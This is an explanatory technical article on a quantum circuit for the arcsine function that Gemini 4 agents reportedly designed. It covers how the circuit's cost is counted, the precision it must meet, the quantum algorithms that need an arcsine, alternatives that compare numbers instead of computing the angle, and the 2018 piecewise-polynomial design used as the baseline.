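# The 290-fold cheaper quantum arcsine routine found by Gemini 4 agents

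## What the routine computes and how its cost is counted

In November 2026 Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI reported that teams of AI agents had designed a quantum circuit for the arcsine function with an estimated cost 290 times lower than that of a circuit based on a 2018 design. The agents ran on Gemini 4, Google's family of language models, and wrote circuits, tested them and proved facts about them. Cost here means the number of qubits multiplied by the number of resource-intensive gates. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, put it at about 108 million or more for the older circuit and 369,800 for the new one. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) presented the work on the company's blog on 23 November, in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*.

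The arcsine takes a number between −1 and 1 and gives the angle whose sine is that number. The arcsine of 0.5, for instance, is 30 degrees, or about 0.5236 radians. Most quantum algorithms that need the arcsine turn stored numbers into rotation angles, and computing it often takes more resources than the rest of the algorithm. This is partly because of how quantum circuits do arithmetic and partly because of the shape of the function.

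### Computing on every input at once

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, which engineers can build from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light (Anthropic, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*, 2026). A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 written as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition.

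A register of 25 qubits has an amplitude for each of the 33,554,432 patterns of 25 bits. Gates act on each pattern separately, and the results add up. So if a circuit writes the arcsine of y next to y for each y, running it once on a superposition of all the y's writes every arcsine next to its input. But a measurement at that point would give only one y, picked at random, and its arcsine. A quantum algorithm gains something only if later gates make the branches of the superposition interfere, so that amplitudes cancel for useless answers and grow for useful ones. The arithmetic before those gates has to leave the superposition intact for that to work.

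The circuit therefore can't choose which operations to run based on its input. A maths library on a laptop may check whether y is below 0.5 and then run only the formula for that case. Häner, Roetteler and Svore (2018) point out in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic* that such an if-statement on a quantum computer collapses the state and loses the potential speedup. The circuit has to contain the gates for both formulas, with control qubits turning their effect on or off in each branch. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that every case adds its gates to the total, even a case that applies to a handful of inputs.

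The other consequence is that the circuit must be reversible. Every quantum operation except measurement has an inverse, so the circuit can't destroy information. An ordinary AND gate does, because an output of 0 could come from inputs of 00, 01 or 10. The quantum version, the Toffoli gate, acts on three qubits. It leaves the first two, a and b, unchanged and flips the third if a and b are both 1. Applying the gate again undoes the flip.

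### Scratch qubits and a small example

Suppose a circuit has to compute the AND of three input qubits a, b and c into a result qubit t that starts at 0. A Toffoli gate handles only two inputs at a time, so the circuit needs an ancilla, a scratch qubit s that starts at 0, to hold the intermediate value ab.

| Step | s holds | t holds | T gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of a and b into s | ab | 0 | 4 |
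| AND of s and c into t | ab | abc | 4 |
| Erase s | 0 | abc | 0 |

A laptop could skip the last step because t already holds the answer, but on a quantum computer the value left in s can disrupt later steps. Suppose b = 1, c = 0, and a is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The answer abc is 0 in both branches, so the computation should leave a unchanged. A Hadamard gate, which turns 0 into an equal superposition and turns that superposition back into 0, should then return a to 0 with certainty. But if s still holds ab, it is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. This entangles a with s, so the branches no longer interfere, and measuring a after the Hadamard gate gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Any later step that relies on interference in a will fail.

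Erasing intermediate values to prevent this is called uncomputation. The obvious method is to run the first Toffoli gate again, which flips s back to 0 wherever ab = 1. Another method avoids the second Toffoli gate by using a measurement. Measuring s directly would reveal ab and collapse the superposition, so the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to s first. The outcome is then 0 or 1 with equal probability and carries no information about ab. If it is 0, no correction is needed. If it is 1, the branches with ab = 1 have picked up a minus sign, which the circuit removes by applying a CZ gate to a and b. This gate flips the sign exactly when both are 1. The circuit can then reset s to 0 and reuse it. The last row of the table assumes this method, so it shows no T gates.

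Large circuits face the same problem repeatedly. Each intermediate value occupies qubits until the circuit erases it, and erasing it too early means computing it again later. Häner and colleagues tabulate how the number of steps depends on the number of registers available for intermediate results, using a chain of calculations in which each needs the result of the one before. With eight registers, a chain of eight calculations takes 15 steps, counting the erasures. With four registers it takes 25, because the circuit has to erase some results early and recompute them, and with three it is impossible.

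### Why T gates set the price

Real qubits make errors far too often for a calculation of thousands of gates. Error correction addresses this by spreading each logical qubit over many noisy physical ones and checking them repeatedly. In the surface code, a leading scheme, a logical qubit takes up a square block of physical qubits. A block 25 on a side would use 625 of them, so 100 logical qubits would need more than 60,000. Anthropic says today's machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits. No one can run either arcsine circuit yet, so all the costs are counts of what a future machine would have to do.

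Error correction changes which gates need the most resources. Clifford gates, which include the NOT, CNOT (which flips one qubit if another is 1), Hadamard and CZ gates, need few. Control software can keep track of some of them without physically applying them, and fold others into measurements that the machine makes anyway. But Clifford gates alone give no quantum advantage, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. Adding one more gate makes every quantum computation possible. This is usually the T gate, which leaves 0 unchanged and turns the phase of 1 by 45 degrees.

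To apply a T gate to a logical qubit in the surface code, an error-corrected machine prepares a separate qubit in a "magic state" and uses it up, because it can't apply the gate directly. Magic states are noisy at first and need cleaning. *Hunting for quantum-classical crossover in condensed matter problems* (2022) describes a standard protocol that turns 15 noisy magic states into a single clean one, reducing an error rate p to 35p³. If p is one in a thousand, the clean state has an error rate of 3.5 in a hundred million, and the protocol fails and has to start over about 1.5% of the time. Preparing the magic state is the slowest part of the gate. Newer methods for producing good magic states have since appeared, but Shirobokov and colleagues still treat magic states as the largest use of resources.

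A Toffoli gate isn't a Clifford gate either, so building one also takes T gates. The textbook construction uses seven. With a clean ancilla and the measurement trick from the example above, four are enough. Shirobokov and colleagues use that count, which is why 4s appear in the table. Ordinary logic on a quantum computer therefore uses nearly all its T gates for ANDs, since XORs need only CNOT gates, which use no T gates.

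That leaves the question of how to combine gates and qubits into one number. The paper uses the spacetime cost

Q · 𝒯 = (peak number of logical qubits) × (total number of T gates),

where Q includes the ancillas. The small circuit above has five qubits and eight T gates, for a cost of 40. Had it erased s with a third Toffoli gate at the standard price of four, the cost would have been 60.

If the machine makes magic states at a steady rate and uses each one as it arrives, the running time grows with the number of T gates. The size of the machine grows with the number of qubits, so multiplying the two counts measures how much of the machine the calculation occupies and for how long. The product also discourages designs that save some T gates by filling thousands of extra qubits with copies of tables, or save a few qubits by recomputing everything over and over. In the chain of eight calculations,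 four registers and 25 steps give a product of 100, which is better than the 120 from eight registers and 15 steps. How closely the product reflects the resources a real machine needs depends on the hardware, since some designs can run many T gates in parallel or store idle qubits with little overhead.

### The exact task

The specification that Shirobokov and colleagues gave the agents asks for a circuit with the following action:

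|y⟩ |b⟩ |0…0⟩ → |y⟩ |b + z(y) mod 2²⁵⟩ |0…0⟩

Here y is the input, b is whatever the output register contains, and the zeros are the ancillas. The function z(y) is the circuit's approximation to arcsin(y). The agents could choose z, the number of ancillas and the gates, provided they used Clifford gates, T gates and measurements.

Both registers have 25 qubits and hold fixed-point numbers, in which the binary point stays in the same place. One bit gives the sign, one is the integer bit and the other 23 are fractional. The registers can therefore hold numbers from −2 up to just below 2 in steps of 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The integer bit is needed because the arcsine can be as large as π/2, about 1.571. The 23 fractional bits match the precision of the 32-bit floating-point numbers used on ordinary computers.

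The circuit adds its answer, z(y), to b, whereas a program on a laptop would overwrite b. Unlike overwriting, addition is reversible, so running the circuit backwards subtracts z(y) and restores b. The "mod 2²⁵" means that sums too big for the register wrap around. For example, if b holds 1.75 and the circuit adds 0.5236, the total of 2.2736 is out of range and becomes −1.7264. Subtracting 0.5236 still gives 1.75. An algorithm that starts with b = 0 leaves the plain arcsine in the register and can erase it later by running the circuit backwards.

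The two data registers take 50 qubits in any design, so the agents could reduce Q only by using fewer ancillas. Their final circuit has 50 ancillas, for a total of 100 qubits.

The specification allows an absolute error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ at each of the 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) grid points from −1 to 1. This tolerance is 1.049 times the grid step of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The true arcsine almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so even a perfect calculation can be off by up to half a step after its result is rounded to the nearest one. That leaves about 0.55 of a step, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, for the other errors, which come from using an approximate formula, storing its coefficients with finitely many digits, and dropping low-order bits to simplify multiplication. A circuit that cut off the extra digits instead of rounding could lose almost a full step, leaving only about a twentieth of a step for these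 errors.

For the input y = 0.5, the arcsine is about 4,392,264.88 grid steps, and the specification accepts only 4,392,264 or 4,392,265 as the circuit's answer. For roughly nine inputs in ten, two neighbouring values like these are acceptable, and for the rest there are three. A designer can therefore look for coefficients that take few resources to produce and still give an acceptable answer for every input.

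The circuit must meet three requirements exactly: it must leave y unchanged, add to b a number that depends only on y, and return every ancilla to 0. It must do this for all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible contents of the input and output registers, including values of y beyond 1, which have no arcsine. A minus sign introduced on only some of the branches would also violate the specification, because it would spoil later interference, even though measuring the registers directly could not detect it.

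### Where the arcsine gets steep

Most of the difficulty is near the ends of the interval. The slope of the arcsine at y is 1/√(1 − y²), which grows without limit as y approaches 1 or −1, even though the arcsine itself stays finite and reaches π/2 at y = 1.

A polynomial is a natural way to compute a smooth function with additions and multiplications. The power series for the arcsine begins y + y³/6 + 3y⁵/40, and the table shows how many terms it takes to get within 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of the true value, ignoring rounding.

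| y | Slope | Terms of the power series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | about 50 |
| 0.9999 | 70.7 | about 36,000 |
| 1 − 2⁻²³ (last grid point before 1) | 2,048 | about 19 million |

The power series is impractical near 1. Better-chosen polynomials need far fewer terms, but no polynomial can match arcsine's infinite slope at −1 and 1. Over the whole interval, the error of even the best single polynomial shrinks only in proportion to one over its degree. Häner and colleagues found that a polynomial alone works well between −0.5 and 0.5 but not near the ends, and Shirobokov and colleagues give the same reason for seeking an alternative. Iterative methods based on shifts and additions avoid the high degree but require long chains of reversible operations.

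A high-degree polynomial needs many gates because each extra term usually requires another multiplication. Long multiplication of two 25-bit numbers takes 25 × 25 = 625 ANDs just for the products of single digits. At four T gates per AND, that is 2,500 T gates before any additions, and the intermediate results occupy qubits until the circuit erases them. The agents' entire circuit has 3,698 T gates, fewer than two such multiplications would need.

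The steep slope also magnifies small errors in the input. Near 0, moving the input by one grid step moves the arcsine by about one step. At 0.9999, it moves the arcsine by about 71 steps, and between the last grid point before 1 and 1 itself, by 4,096. So a circuit can't save work near the ends by ignoring the lowest bits of y.

The arcsine specification sets the same error limit, 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, for inputs near ±1 as for inputs near 0. Only 1,678 of the nearly 16.8 million inputs, about one in ten thousand, have an absolute value above 0.9999, so a circuit that failed on all of them would still pass most random tests. Gu and colleagues note that when a task permits a small, controlled failure probability, a circuit can sometimes leave out parts that only rare inputs need. A looser specification would have let the designer give up on the inputs near ±1 in this way.

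## Why quantum algorithms need an arcsine

Quantum algorithms often store a number as bits in a register but need an amplitude of the same size, because interference acts on amplitudes. Converting the number to an amplitude takes a rotation whose angle is the number's arcsine.

### From a number to an amplitude

Rotating a fresh qubit by an angle θ takes it from |0⟩ to cos θ |0⟩ + sin θ |1⟩. If a branch of the superposition holds a number a between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs the step

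|a⟩|0⟩ → |a⟩(√(1 − a²) |0⟩ + a |1⟩).

The amplitude of 1 is a, and the amplitude of 0 has to be √(1 − a²) because the two probabilities add up to 1. Matching these amplitudes with those from the rotation gives sin θ = a, so θ = arcsin(a).

Each branch holds a different a, so no single rotation works for all of them. The circuit instead runs the arcsine routine to write θ into scratch qubits as a binary number. Each scratch qubit then controls a fixed rotation that takes effect only where that qubit is 1. The bit worth 1/2 controls a rotation by half a radian, the bit worth 1/4 controls a rotation by a quarter, and so on, so the angles in each branch add up to that branch's θ. Finally, the circuit runs the arcsine routine backwards to erase θ, so each conversion runs the routine twice.

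For a = 0.6, θ is about 0.6435 radians, or 0.101001001… in binary. The table shows how the qubit changes as each bit that equals 1 acts on it.

| Bit of θ | Total angle so far | Amplitude of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.4794 |
| 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.5851 |
| 1/64 | 0.640625 | 0.5977 |
| 1/512 | 0.642578 | 0.5993 |
| All 23 fractional bits | 0.643501 | 0.6000 |

If the algorithm skipped the arcsine and used the bits of a to control the rotations directly, a = 0.6 would give an angle of 0.6 and an amplitude of sin(0.6), which is about 0.565 instead of 0.6. For a = 1, the amplitude would be 0.841 instead of 1. The shortfall is negligible for small a and grows to 16% at a = 1, so rescaling by a constant can't correct it.

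The rotations also take T gates. In *Quantum state preparation without coherent arithmetic*, McArdle, Gilyén and Berta (2022) use a typical figure of 30 T gates per rotation and build each controlled rotation from two plain ones. A 25-bit angle would then take about 1,500 T gates, far fewer than the arcsine circuits of 2018 use.

### Loading a probability distribution

In *Creating superpositions that correspond to efficiently integrable probability distributions*, Grover and Rudolph (2002) set out to prepare a register in which each pattern i has the amplitude √pᵢ, for a given list of probabilities pᵢ. They wanted to process this superposition further, for example by starting a quantum search with more weight on the likelier answers, since measuring it would only produce random samples, which an ordinary computer can also do. Zalka had proposed the same method in 1998, according to *Quantum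 Encoding of Structured Data with Matrix Product States* (2025).

The method adds one qubit at a time, and each new qubit cuts every region of the distribution in half. Suppose the register already has the right amplitudes for 2ᵐ regions. Let f(i) be the share of region i's probability that lies in its left half. The circuit computes θᵢ = arccos √f(i) into scratch qubits, rotates the new qubit by θᵢ, and erases θᵢ. The new qubit is then 0 with probability f(i) and 1 with probability 1 − f(i). An arccosine is π/2 minus an arcsine, so the circuit can compute it with an arcsine routine and one subtraction.

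*A Rigorous and Self-Contained Proof of the Grover-Rudolph State Preparation Algorithm* (2026) illustrates the angles with a small example, a tent-shaped density on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises in a straight line to a peak at 1/2 and falls back to 0. Three qubits divide the interval into eight pieces.

| Qubit added | Region | Share in its left half | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Whole interval | 1/2 | 45° |
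| Second | Left half | 1/4 | 60° |
| Second | Right half | 3/4 | 30° |
| Third | First quarter | 1/4 | 60° |
| Third | Second quarter | 5/12 | 49.8° |
| Third | Third quarter | 7/12 | 40.2° |
| Third | Fourth quarter | 3/4 | 30° |

The piece just left of the peak has the pattern 011. Its amplitude is cos 45° × sin 60° × sin 49.8°, or about 0.468. Squaring that gives 0.219, the piece's exact probability.

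A designer could calculate seven angles beforehand and build the rotations into the circuit. But n qubits need 2ⁿ − 1 angles, or about 4.3 billion for 32 qubits, so the quantum computer has to calculate them itself. It does this for all regions at once, so it needs only one arcsine calculation for each added qubit, or n for the whole register.

The method always succeeds, but it only suits distributions whose integrals are easy to compute. If there's no formula for the integral, the circuit can estimate it by sampling, with an error that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples. *Quantum Encoding of Structured Data with Matrix Product States* points out that this error cancels the quadratic speedup of quantum Monte Carlo integration, one of the main reasons for loading a distribution.

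### Solving linear equations

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) gives an algorithm for solving Ax = b for the vector x, given a matrix A and a vector b. It relies on the eigenvectors of A, the vectors that A stretches without turning. A stretches each eigenvector by a factor λ, called its eigenvalue. If b is a sum of eigenvectors, x is the same sum with each term divided by its λ, so the algorithm has to multiply the amplitude of each eigenvector by 1/λ.

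It first prepares b as a quantum state. Next, a routine called phase estimation writes λ into a register beside each eigenvector. The arcsine comes after this: the circuit computes arcsin(C/λ) and rotates an ancilla by that angle, which gives

√(1 − C²/λ²) |0⟩ + (C/λ) |1⟩.

The constant C is at most the smallest eigenvalue, so C/λ never exceeds 1. The circuit then undoes the phase estimation, which erases λ, and measures the ancilla. If the result is 1, the register holds a state proportional to x.

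In this example, the matrix has rows (0.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.625), b = (1, 0), and C = 0.2. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, and b contains each with an amplitude of 0.707.

| Eigenvalue λ | C/λ | arcsin(C/λ) in radians | Amplitude with ancilla at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2014 | 0.141 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9273 | 0.566 |

The amplitudes are now in the ratio 1 to 4, the same as the ratio of 1/λ for the two eigenvalues. Measuring the ancilla gives 1 with probability 0.34, and the register then holds a state proportional to the solution, (2.5, −1.5). Raising C to its limit of 0.25 would increase the probability to 0.53, but C/λ would then be exactly 1 for the smaller eigenvalue. The arcsine is steepest and hardest to compute near 1, so a choice of C that makes success more likely also makes the arcsine harder to compute.

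One shortcut is to assume that arcsin(x) ≈ x. *Approximative lookup-tables and arbitrary function rotations for facilitating NISQ-implementations of the HHL* (2023) warns that this causes large errors when C/λ is large. In the example, the ratio of the amplitudes would be 3.61 instead of 4. Reducing C tenfold, to 0.02, brings the ratio to 3.996 but cuts the chance of success a hundredfold, to 0.0034.

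How often the arcsine runs depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Each attempt's chance of success can be as low as about 1/κ². Amplitude amplification, which runs a circuit forwards and backwards to build up the amplitude of the desired result, reduces the repetitions from about κ² to about κ. A matrix with κ = 1,000 may still need on the order of a thousand rounds, each of which runs the arcsine. Harrow and colleagues suggest preparing b with the Grover–Rudolph method, which can require more arcsines.

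A designer can again list the angles in advance if the register is small. *Solving Linear Systems on Quantum Hardware with Hybrid HHL++* (2021) describes a circuit with 2ⁿ − 1 controlled rotations, one for every non-zero value of an n-bit eigenvalue. At 25 bits, that would be more than 33 million rotations.

### Accepting and rejecting

The Metropolis algorithm, a standard tool for simulating matter at a given temperature, makes small random changes to a system. It keeps every change that lowers the energy. A change that raises the energy by ΔE is kept with probability exp(−βΔE), where β is one over the temperature in suitable units. In *Quantum Metropolis Sampling* (2009), Temme, Osborne and colleagues adapted the algorithm to quantum systems.

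One step of their algorithm starts from a state with a known energy Eᵢ and applies a random change, which produces a superposition of states with different energies. Phase estimation writes the new energy Eₖ into each branch. Measuring Eₖ would collapse the superposition, and the algorithm could no longer undo a rejected change. The circuit therefore rotates one ancilla qubit so that its 1 state has amplitude √f, where f is the Metropolis acceptance probability. It then measures only this qubit, which reveals only whether the change is accepted or rejected.

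Temme and colleagues specify the rotation only by its matrix. A circuit for it can compute √f = exp(−βΔE/2) and then take its arcsine. For instance, if βΔE = 1, √f is 0.607 and the angle is 0.652 radians. Every change that lowers the energy has f = 1 and needs arcsin(1), so this algorithm also heavily uses the end of the interval.

An accepted change needs one conversion, and a rejected change needs more. A classical program would restore a saved copy of the old state, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied. The algorithm therefore alternates two measurements. One repeats the accept-or-reject test, which contains the rotation both forwards and backwards. The other checks whether the old energy is back, and the process ends when it is. After n repetitions, the chance that the algorithm still hasn't restored the old energy is at most 1/(2e(n + 1)), where e is about 2.718. By this bound,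 a run of 1,000 steps would have to allow up to about 370 repetitions per rejected change to guarantee at least an even chance of finishing. Temme and colleagues call the bound very loose, because the actual chance of failure falls exponentially.

Rejection sampling is the general idea behind this. To turn samples from one distribution into samples from another, a program keeps each sample with a probability chosen so that the kept samples follow the second distribution. *Quantum rejection sampling* (Ozols, Roetteler and Roland, 2011) develops the quantum version, which changes amplitudes πₖ into amplitudes σₖ. One way is to rotate an ancilla so that its 1 state has amplitude γσₖ/πₖ in branch k, where γ is the largest constant that keeps all these amplitudes at or below 1.

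Suppose a register has the amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6 and the target is 0.6 and 0.8. Then γ is 0.75, and the two branches need the arcsines of 0.5625 and 1. When the ancilla is 1, the amplitudes are 0.45 and 0.6, which is the target multiplied by 0.75. Amplitude amplification removes this scaling. Ozols and colleagues proved that to succeed with certainty, the number of uses of the original state must grow in proportion to the largest σₖ/πₖ, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Every round includes the rotation, so the number of arcsines grows in the same proportion.

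They also showed that the linear-equations algorithm implicitly used this technique, and that the technique speeds up the main step of quantum Metropolis sampling. More recently, *Improved Dual Attack and Trapdoor Sampling via Quantum Rejection Sampling* (2026) applied an acceptance rotation of this kind to problems in lattice cryptography.

### How much of the total is arcsine

Shirobokov and colleagues name these four uses and state that the arcsine often accounts for most of an algorithm's resource-intensive gates. Whether it does depends heavily on what else the algorithm computes.

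McArdle and colleagues itemise one case in which the arcsine uses only a small share of the gates. They estimate the gates needed to load tanh(x), an S-shaped function used in neural networks, into 32 qubits. With the Grover–Rudolph method, the angle for the last qubit depends on two integrals, each of which needs two evaluations of tanh. Including the runs that erase intermediate results, the calculation takes eight runs of a tanh circuit at 23,095 Toffoli gates each and two runs of an arcsine circuit at 7,784 each. The total is about 200,000 Toffoli gates, of which the arcsine accounts for less than 8%. The estimate covers only the last of the 32 steps, so it is a lower bound for the whole procedure.

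The 7,784 comes from a table in the 2018 paper by Häner and colleagues. The full-range circuit that Shirobokov and colleagues assembled from the same paper uses 110,144 Toffolis, including erasures. Replacing the two runs at 7,784 with that number would raise the arcsine's share to about 37%.

At the other extreme, Grover published a method in 2000, before his work with Rudolph, that assumes an oracle. This is a subroutine that writes each pattern's wanted amplitude into a register as a number. The circuit only has to turn that number into an amplitude, so if the oracle's own gates aren't counted, nearly all the remaining gates compute the arcsine. Sanders, Low and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box quantum state preparation without arithmetic*, put the arcsine at more than 11,000 Toffolis per round of amplitude amplification for 30-bit numbers. In practice the oracle needs gates too. The tanh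 circuit, for example, takes about three times as many gates as the 7,784-Toffoli arcsine.

### Comparing instead of computing

Sanders and colleagues then removed the arcsine from Grover's method. Their circuit adds a reference register and puts it into an equal superposition of all its values. It compares each value with the stored number and sets a flag qubit to 0 if the reference value is smaller and to 1 otherwise. The larger the stored number, the more branches have the flag at 0.

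With three bits, the number 0.625 is 5/8 and the register holds 5. The reference register has eight values, 0 to 7, each with an amplitude of 1/√8. Five of them are smaller than 5, so five branches have the flag at 0. The circuit then applies a Hadamard gate to each reference qubit, which undoes the equal superposition. Each of the five branches contributes 1/√8 × 1/√8 = 1/8 to the pattern 000, so the branch with the flag at 0 and the reference register at 000 has an amplitude of 5/8, which is exactly 0.625.

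Comparing two n-bit numbers takes n Toffolis, and the Hadamards use no T gates. Sanders and colleagues compare this count with the arcsine counts from Häner and colleagues.

| Bits | Toffolis for the comparison | Toffolis for the arcsine | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 17 | 4,872 | 286 |
| 23 | 23 | 7,784 | 338 |
| 30 | 30 | 11,264 | 375 |

The ratios slightly understate the saving, because the arcsine column leaves out the controlled rotations that follow. Even the Gemini agents' arcsine takes 3,698 T gates, while a 25-bit comparison takes 100.

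This method uses as many rounds of amplitude amplification as Grover's, so the saving per round carries over to the whole algorithm except the oracle. The comparison needs 3n + 1 qubits for the stored number, the reference register, the flag and the workspace. A variant uses only 2n + 2 qubits but nearly twice as many Toffoli gates. The comparison also avoids the rounding error of an approximate arcsine, leaving only the error from truncating the number to n bits.

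Some tasks take more work. If the target amplitude is the square root of the stored number, the circuit skips the last Hadamards but needs an extra cleaning step at the end. If the stored number is also complex and is given as real and imaginary parts, the circuit again needs some multiplications, but it still doesn't have to calculate a square root.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Quantum State Preparation with Inverse Coefficients*, extended the comparison to amplitudes proportional to 1/λ, so it can replace the rotation in the linear-equations algorithm. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, had already built the division by λ from a Fourier or Chebyshev series, without phase estimation. Their method never stores λ in a register, so there's no number to convert. The gain was mainly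 in precision. The running time grows with a power of the number of correct digits, whereas in the original algorithm it grows tenfold with each extra digit.

### Reshaping the amplitudes directly

McArdle and colleagues start from the naive rotation, in which the bits of a number control the angles directly. As the 0.6 example showed, this produces the sine of the number instead of the number. They then correct the sine with a polynomial.

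Suppose the target amplitude for each x between 0 and 1 is some function f(x). The naive rotation gives y = sin(x), so the circuit has to turn y into f(arcsin(y)). A designer uses an ordinary computer to find a polynomial close to this function and a list of fixed rotation angles that produce it. The quantum circuit then alternates the naive rotation and its inverse with rotations by those fixed angles, which makes the amplitude the polynomial of y. The arcsine is needed only in the classical calculation of the polynomial. Since x stops at 1 radian, y stops at 0.841, well short of the steep part of the arcsine near y = 1.

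McArdle and colleagues compare the Toffoli gate counts of three methods for the tanh example on 32 qubits. One is a 2021 version of Grover's oracle method, with the tanh circuit as the oracle. Its gate count covers only the three runs of the tanh circuit, so using Sanders and colleagues' comparison to convert the numbers would hardly change it.

| Method | Extra qubits | Toffolis |
| --- | --- | --- |
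| Polynomial | 3 | 97,000 |
| Grover's oracle method (2021 version) | 216 | 69,000 |
| Grover–Rudolph (last step only) | more than 959 | more than 200,000 |

Whether the oracle method needs fewer gates than the polynomial method depends on how many T gates count as one Toffoli. Nearly all the polynomial method's gates are rotations, and McArdle and colleagues convert the rotations' T gates at two per Toffoli, which makes the oracle method seem to need fewer gates. At four per Toffoli, the rate that Shirobokov and colleagues use, the polynomial method needs about 195,000 T gates and the oracle method about 277,000. The polynomial method also needs fewer qubits.

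The polynomial works best for smooth functions. McArdle and colleagues can't use it to efficiently load √x, a function that matters for pricing financial derivatives, on the interval from 0 to 1 because the slope at 0 is infinite. The comparison doesn't have this problem, since it takes whatever number the register holds. It's the natural choice when the numbers come from a table or an earlier calculation, while the polynomial is better suited to a smooth formula when there are few qubits to spare.

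A computed arcsine can still be the better option when the function is close to zero over most of the interval, because both methods rely on amplitude amplification and need more rounds of it in that case. A flat-topped peak that covers a millionth of the interval would take on the order of a thousand rounds, unless the circuit can start from a state that already resembles the peak. Grover and Rudolph's method needs no amplification because it keeps both outcomes of every rotation. For the same reason, it can't simply replace the rotation with a comparison, which gives a clean amplitude in the successful branch but leaves unwanted values in the reference register in the other branch.

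## The 2018 design behind the baseline

When an algorithm must compute an arcsine, the circuit has to build it from additions and multiplications. Häner and colleagues published a general method for smooth functions in 2018, then extended it to the arcsine by adding a square root. A 2013 circuit had evaluated the sine several times to narrow down the angle. For inputs up to 0.5, the 2018 design takes about as many gates as a single sine, and it includes the square root only to handle larger inputs. Shirobokov and colleagues built their baseline from the 2018 design's two main parts, the polynomial and the square root.

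### Many polynomials for little more than the price of one

A low-degree polynomial can closely approximate a curve only over a short interval, so the method divides the domain into pieces and gives each its own polynomial. An ordinary computer chooses the pieces in advance. Starting from the left end, it runs the Remez algorithm, which finds the polynomial of a given degree with the smallest worst-case error. If that error is above the allowed limit, the computer halves the interval and tries again, then uses binary search to find the widest piece that stays within the limit. The next piece starts where that one ends.

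The quantum circuit evaluates a cubic in the form

((a₃x + a₂)x + a₁)x + a₀,

which takes three multiplications and three additions. Each step writes its result into a new register, so a polynomial of degree d occupies d + 1 registers until the circuit erases the intermediate results.

Inputs in different pieces need different coefficients, but the circuit designed by Häner and colleagues handles all the pieces with one polynomial evaluation. It compares x with the boundaries of the pieces and writes the number of the matching piece into a small label register, which needs four qubits for 16 pieces. It then uses the label to load one of that piece's coefficients into another register. In a superposition, this register can hold different coefficients in different branches, and a single adder acts on all of them at once. The circuit then erases the coefficient, loads the next one and repeats.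 The simplest circuit would instead evaluate every piece's polynomial in turn, with control qubits switching off all but the right one, so 16 pieces would take 16 evaluations.

This works well because loading a known constant is easy. Once a flag qubit marks the branches with a given label, CNOT gates alone can write the constant's bits. The Toffoli gates go into recognising the label. The formulas in the 2018 paper give these counts for a cubic on 35-bit numbers, before the circuit erases its intermediate results:

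| Task | Toffolis |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluate one polynomial | 6,489 |
| Find the right piece out of 16 | 2,240 |
| Load the coefficients for 16 pieces | 768 |
| Total for 16 pieces with shared arithmetic | 9,497 |
| 16 separate evaluations | 103,824 |

Sixteen polynomials thus take 46% more Toffolis than one, instead of 16 times as many. The overhead does grow with the number of pieces, so a designer has to balance more pieces against a higher degree. Häner and colleagues tabulate the options for exp(−x) with an error of 10⁻⁷:

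| Degree | Pieces | Qubits | Toffolis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 31 | 149 | 17,304 |
| 4 | 15 | 184 | 15,690 |
| 5 | 9 | 220 | 16,956 |
| 6 | 7 | 255 | 18,662 |

Degree 4 needs the fewest gates, but the cubic has the lowest product of qubits and gates because it stores fewer intermediate results.

### Moving large inputs back below 0.5

Arcsine's slope is infinite at ±1, and cutting the interval into pieces doesn't change that. Häner and colleagues took their solution from Cephes, a maths library for ordinary computers. They use a polynomial for inputs up to 0.5 and convert every larger input into one in that range.

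The arcsine is an odd function, meaning that arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y). The circuit can therefore make y positive, compute the arcsine and restore the sign at the end. The polynomial also needs only odd powers of y, so it has the form

arcsin(y) ≈ y(c₀ + c₁y² + c₂y⁴ + c₃y⁶).

The part in brackets is a cubic in y². Häner and colleagues count this as degree 3, although the full polynomial has degree 7 in y.

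For inputs above 0.5, the circuit uses the identity

arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − y)/2)).

This follows from the half-angle formula. If φ is the angle whose cosine is y, then arcsin(y) = π/2 − φ, and the sine of φ/2 is √((1 − y)/2). As y goes from 0.5 to 1, the expression under the root falls from 0.25 to 0, so the root falls from 0.5 to 0. The polynomial therefore only has to approximate the gentle part of the arcsine curve, because the square root reproduces the steep part.

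For y = 0.9, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| (1 − 0.9)/2 | 0.05 |
| Square root | 0.2236068 |
| Arcsine of the root | 0.2255134 |
| π/2 minus twice that | 1.1197695 |

The last number is arcsin(0.9), or about 64.2 degrees. After the conversion, four terms of the power series, instead of about 50, are enough to get within 9 × 10⁻⁸ of the correct value.

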